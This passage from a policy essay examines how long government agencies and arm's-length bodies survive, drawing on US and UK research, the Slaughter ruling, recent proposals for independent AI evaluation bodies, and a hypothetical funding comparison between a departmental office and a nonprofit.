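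The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and PCORI were all created when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and in 2025 Republicans controlled all of these. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed, the Bureau nearly stopped working, and PCORI carried on much as before. But all three had survived 2017 and 2018, when Republicans last had full control. Full control by the party that was in opposition when an institution was created therefore raises the risk of closure, though not enough to make it likely.

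In a second study of almost the same agencies, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether insulation from the President made them last longer. His statistical model of their lifetimes controlled for each agency's function and for whether government was divided when the agency began. The lifetime multipliers below follow from his coefficients.

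| Feature | Agencies with it | Effect on typical lifetime | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42 percent | 1.6 times as long | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 39 | 4.1 times | About 60 percent, against 20 |
| Fixed terms | 59 | 1.5 times | About 35 percent, against 25 |
| Limit on members from one party | 23 | 3.2 times | More than twice as high |
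| Run by a board or commission | Not given | Half as long | About a third as high |

The last row is evidence that a board alone does not protect an agency. Commissions whose members have no fixed terms or party limits did worse than agencies with a single head. The result for fixed terms is the weakest in the table, since it only just passes a lenient statistical test. The budget-review result comes from a mixed group of 39 that includes government corporations and offices belonging to Congress and the courts.

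Powerful supporters may help an agency both get better protections and live longer, which would make the protections look more effective than they are. Lewis had no measure of an agency's outside support, so he used its type of work as a substitute. That probably removes some of the bias but not all of it.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that an agency's risk of being closed doesn't simply fall as it gets older. The paper's explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to want it gone. An AI access broker that survives its first two years may just not have given politicians a reason to close it yet. The paper also found that agencies are safer when deficits are high, since closing one costs money at first.

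### British bodies

Public bodies are likely to be less secure in Britain, because a government with a Commons majority can usually pass whatever law it wants. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) tracked 723 bodies at arm's length from ministers from 1985 to 2008. They found that 420 ended, counting mergers and replacements, at a median age of ten years.

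A body's purpose made a large difference to its risk. Compared with bodies that represented consumers or other groups, regulators faced about half the risk in any given year, and bodies set up to supply expertise faced about three-quarters. The expertise category is the closest to an AI tester, but its result is statistically uncertain. Bodies with their own executive functions and staff faced little more than half the risk that advisory bodies faced.

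A change in the government's politics made no measurable difference, but the period contained only one change of ruling party, in 1997, so the finding offers only limited reassurance for a broker in Britain. *Agency termination in the UK* (2015), a study of the coalition's 2010 cull of public bodies, also found no significant effect of political turnover. In that round, advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be listed for abolition or merger.

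In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2015), James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, which carry out government services and sit closer to ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those in the news. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on budget appropriations had some protection.

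The AI Security Institute is a division of a department, so it fits neither dataset. It has more in common with the executive agencies, since ministers can reorganize it without a new law and newspapers often write about it. Its growth under three prime ministers is therefore somewhat better than one would expect from this research.

### Do the findings hold after 2025?

The American data end in 1997, and a later case does not fit them well. The United States Institute of Peace had a statute, fixed terms, a limit on how many members could come from one party, and the right to send its budget request straight to Congress. By Lewis's estimates, this design is close to ideal, but the administration took over the institute in two weeks. Lewis had excluded it from his data as a "quasi-official" body. He also excluded educational and research institutions, so his results are not a close guide to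 research bodies such as NAIRR.

More seriously, Lewis's explanation for why insulated agencies last depends on rules the Supreme Court has since removed. He argued that these agencies' policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, which leaves Congress little reason to close them. He assumed that their policies stay close because nobody had a measure of policy that worked across agencies. Fixed terms and party limits could keep policy there only while Presidents left members in office. Even then the effect was limited. Lewis cites research showing that Presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments in about two years. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President can gain control almost immediately by removing members.

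These studies also count only closures, but recent governments have disrupted agencies without closing them. Lewis did not count an agency as closed if it had only changed its name or moved. By that standard, the AI testing center survived two renamings, and the consumer bureau survived the months when its staff were under orders not to work. Repeating the study today would probably understate the disruption in 2025 and 2026.

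The findings on elections and statutes have held up better. Public broadcasting lost its money only when one party controlled the presidency and both houses, which is consistent with Lewis's first study. Statutes still make formal closure harder. This research still seems a reasonable basis for judging the risk of abolition, but it is little help in judging whether a surviving body can do its job.

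### What voters lose

In the late 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because "Transportation should be no political football." As President a decade later, he found transport policy split among agencies he couldn't direct and came to support a single department under his own control. Lewis uses the story to show how insulating agencies from politics reduces accountability. The President and Vice President are the only officials the whole country elects, and each insulated agency leaves them less able to do what voters elected them to do.

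The U.S. Supreme Court's majority made this a constitutional argument in *Slaughter*. It quoted James Madison's account of a chain in which every official depends on the President, "and the President on the community."

How much this matters for an access broker depends on what the broker decides. A body that can block the release of a model makes policy for the whole country, and voters have a strong claim to control it through someone they elect. If the body only tests models and reports what it finds, that decision stays with others, and the President can still act on the view that a tested model is safe enough. Insulating the findings therefore takes much less control away from voters than insulating the power to act on them. But the broker still chooses which researchers get scarce computing time and which risks to study, and those are public choices too.

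Another objection is that insulated bodies keep their mistakes. An older Cato Institute commentary argues that government agencies can have "immortality without good performance" and that the law should set dates on which they expire. The institute's more recent *Reforming PCAOB* criticizes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. It argues that the board's standards have lost touch with practice, partly because only two of its five members were accountants with the relevant experience. An AI tester could have the same trouble sooner, since its methods go out of date so quickly. A law that made today's tests permanent would do real harm, because it is still very hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to know, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment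 in 2026* (2026) warns.

But political control does not reliably correct mistakes. James and colleagues found that British ministers, who were free to close failing agencies, instead closed the ones their predecessors had founded. Insulating a body from politics may let it keep a bad policy for years, but without that protection it may lose a good policy for reasons unrelated to the policy's quality.

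The majority in *Slaughter* also doubted that independence from the President is real independence, saying that the result is often only "increased subservience to congressional direction." Lewis's research gives this some support, because he argues that insulated agencies survive by suiting Congress. A broker could therefore avoid any study that embarrasses a committee chair or a large employer in the chair's state. Depending on Congress is still safer than depending on one person, since a majority of members must agree before Congress can cut the money, but that did little to protect the Office of Technology Assessment after a landslide election.

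### Expiry dates, audits and published reports

An expiry date forces legislators to review a body, which partly answers the objection about mistakes. It also gives opponents an easy way to end the body, because they need only block its renewal. For a body that needs time to show results, PCORI's ten years are a better compromise than the five years in the House bill for the AI testing center. A renewal date shortly after an election would let newly elected members decide on renewal.

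Audits check how a body uses its money, but they rarely show whether it asks the right questions. They can also become a means of control if auditors start to second-guess the body's choices. Germany set a sensible limit for the Volkswagen Foundation's public auditors, who may read its accounts but may not dictate how it selects grants.

Publication probably does the most for accountability, because outsiders can then judge the work themselves. The PCAOB has to publish a report on every inspection of a company auditor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) used those reports to question the firms' improved results. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20 percent in 2024, and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent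 in one year.

According to the post, chance would produce the overall drop about once in 14,000 times. The firms may have improved, as they had in the two years before. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had just replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the new board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though it calls this speculation. The duty to publish may not have protected the findings, but it gave outsiders numbers they could question. Outsiders cannot run a similar check on the AI testing center's evaluations of American models, which are unpublished.

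### The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse

The most developed recent proposal for a durable AI evaluation body borrows from this system of company audits. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which the science policy group Federation of American Scientists published on September 28, 2026, asks Congress to create a federal clearinghouse to oversee private firms that audit AI models. The clearinghouse would accredit the firms, pay them with fees from developers who opt in, and decide which firm audits which developer.

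The clearinghouse's main attraction is that it would assign auditors. A firm chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to please that developer. If the clearinghouse collects the fees and picks the auditor, the firm can write a harsh report without losing its next job. The British and American institutes also test models, so the proposal somewhat overstates the present problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select.

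The federation cites *Slaughter*, which leaves federal agencies less independent, as one of its reasons for relying on private auditors. That part of the design makes sense because the auditors, like the staff of NAIRR's operations center, would not be subject to federal layoffs, and their firms could keep working for other clients if the clearinghouse failed.

The clearinghouse itself would be much easier to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court said in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". Accrediting and disciplining audit firms would very likely count as executive power. So even without cutting the clearinghouse's budget, a hostile President could replace its leaders, and the new leaders could withdraw accreditation from a troublesome firm or assign the most important models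 to the most obliging one.

The fees would protect the clearinghouse better. They would continue through a shutdown or a year in which Congress appropriated nothing, provided the statute let the clearinghouse spend them without a further appropriation. They would be less secure against a unified government. A levy on companies and broker-dealers funds the PCAOB, and in 2025 House Republicans proposed ending the levy and moving the board's work into the SEC, as CFO Dive reported. The House passed the plan in that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it. The PCAOB survived and kept the levy, but the SEC still changed the PCAOB's leadership and shrank the organization.

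Voluntary membership is the weakest feature. A developer that expected a bad audit could leave and stop paying fees, and losing one large developer might force the clearinghouse to cut back. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring members to stay for several years and pay in advance. It could also leave accreditation with the government and have a private nonprofit assign auditors by lot from the accredited firms. A new head could not then steer a model to a friendly auditor without publicly changing the rules. Giving auditors the right to publish their own findings after a set period would also make it harder for a captured clearinghouse to suppress them.

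### Other current proposals

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Days later, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, said the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

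Such a body would get its money from the industry rather than from appropriations, so a President could not cut it off through the federal budget, but it would depend on the industry instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated. It recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. It also points out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If the SEC or a similar commission oversaw the new body, a President could also put pressure on it through the commissioners, who probably serve at the President's pleasure after *Slaughter*.

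A President would have fewer ways to interfere with a purely private fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool money in a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set criteria for assessors and approve their methods. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first. This arrangement needs no statute, appropriation or government official on the board, but the companies could stop contributing at any time.

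None of these plans would by itself guarantee access to models. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act goes a little further, stating that developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). An American President can't repeal a European rule, but the White House could still ask developers to withhold models from European evaluators, as it did with Britain's institute.

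### One broker under two designs

Suppose a broker is due $100 million a year and its costs don't rise. In the first design, it is an office in a federal department, with a founding statute, one-year appropriations and a director the department's secretary can dismiss. In the second, it is a private nonprofit whose board the President doesn't appoint. It receives $100 million every October 1 under a standing law, spends $85 million a year and puts the other $15 million into a foundation with separate trustees.

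A President hostile to the broker takes office in January 2029, but Congress still supports it. Congress fails to agree on a budget for fiscal 2030 and passes a full-year continuing resolution at the old level. It votes another $100 million for fiscal 2031, but the President's party wins both houses in November 2030. In June 2031 the new majorities cancel whatever they can.

In the department, a new director starts in February 2029 and halves the rate of spending. The unspent money lapses each September.

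| Fiscal year | Threat | Office in a department | Private nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Hostile President alone | Spends $67 million; $33 million lapses | Spends $85 million, saves $15 million |
| 2030 | Full-year continuing resolution | Spends $50 million; $50 million lapses | Spends $85 million, saves $15 million |
| 2031 | United hostile government | Spends $37.5 million by June, then closes | Spends $85 million, saves $15 million; loses all future payments |
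| 2032 onward | No new federal money | Nothing left | Has $45 million in reserve |

Over three years the office does about $154 million of work and the nonprofit $255 million. The continuing resolution does not cut funding for either. The office receives its full $100 million, but the director declines to spend half. Money without an expiry date would not have protected the office, because Congress would have canceled the accumulated balance in June 2031.

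The nonprofit can keep a core staff for $30 million a year, so its reserve lasts 18 months, until the end of March 2033, after a new President and Congress have taken office. If it had saved only $10 million a year, the money would have run out in September 2032, about five weeks before the election. If the Treasury refused to make the October 2029 payment, the first $15 million in the reserve would cover about two months of normal spending while the nonprofit went to court.

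The nonprofit's advantage depends heavily on its board. If the President could take control of the board, as happened at the Institute of Peace, the work could stop in the first year, and only the money already in the foundation would be safe. The second design would also be much harder to get through Congress, because sponsors would have to offset the cost of the mandatory funding.

Someone who voted for the hostile government might fairly object that the broker is still operating in early 2033, even though voters gave that government's party the presidency in 2028 and both houses in 2030. The broker's defenders could reply that it runs on money an earlier Congress lawfully paid, at about a third of its former size, and that the new majorities ended its federal funding within six months of taking office.
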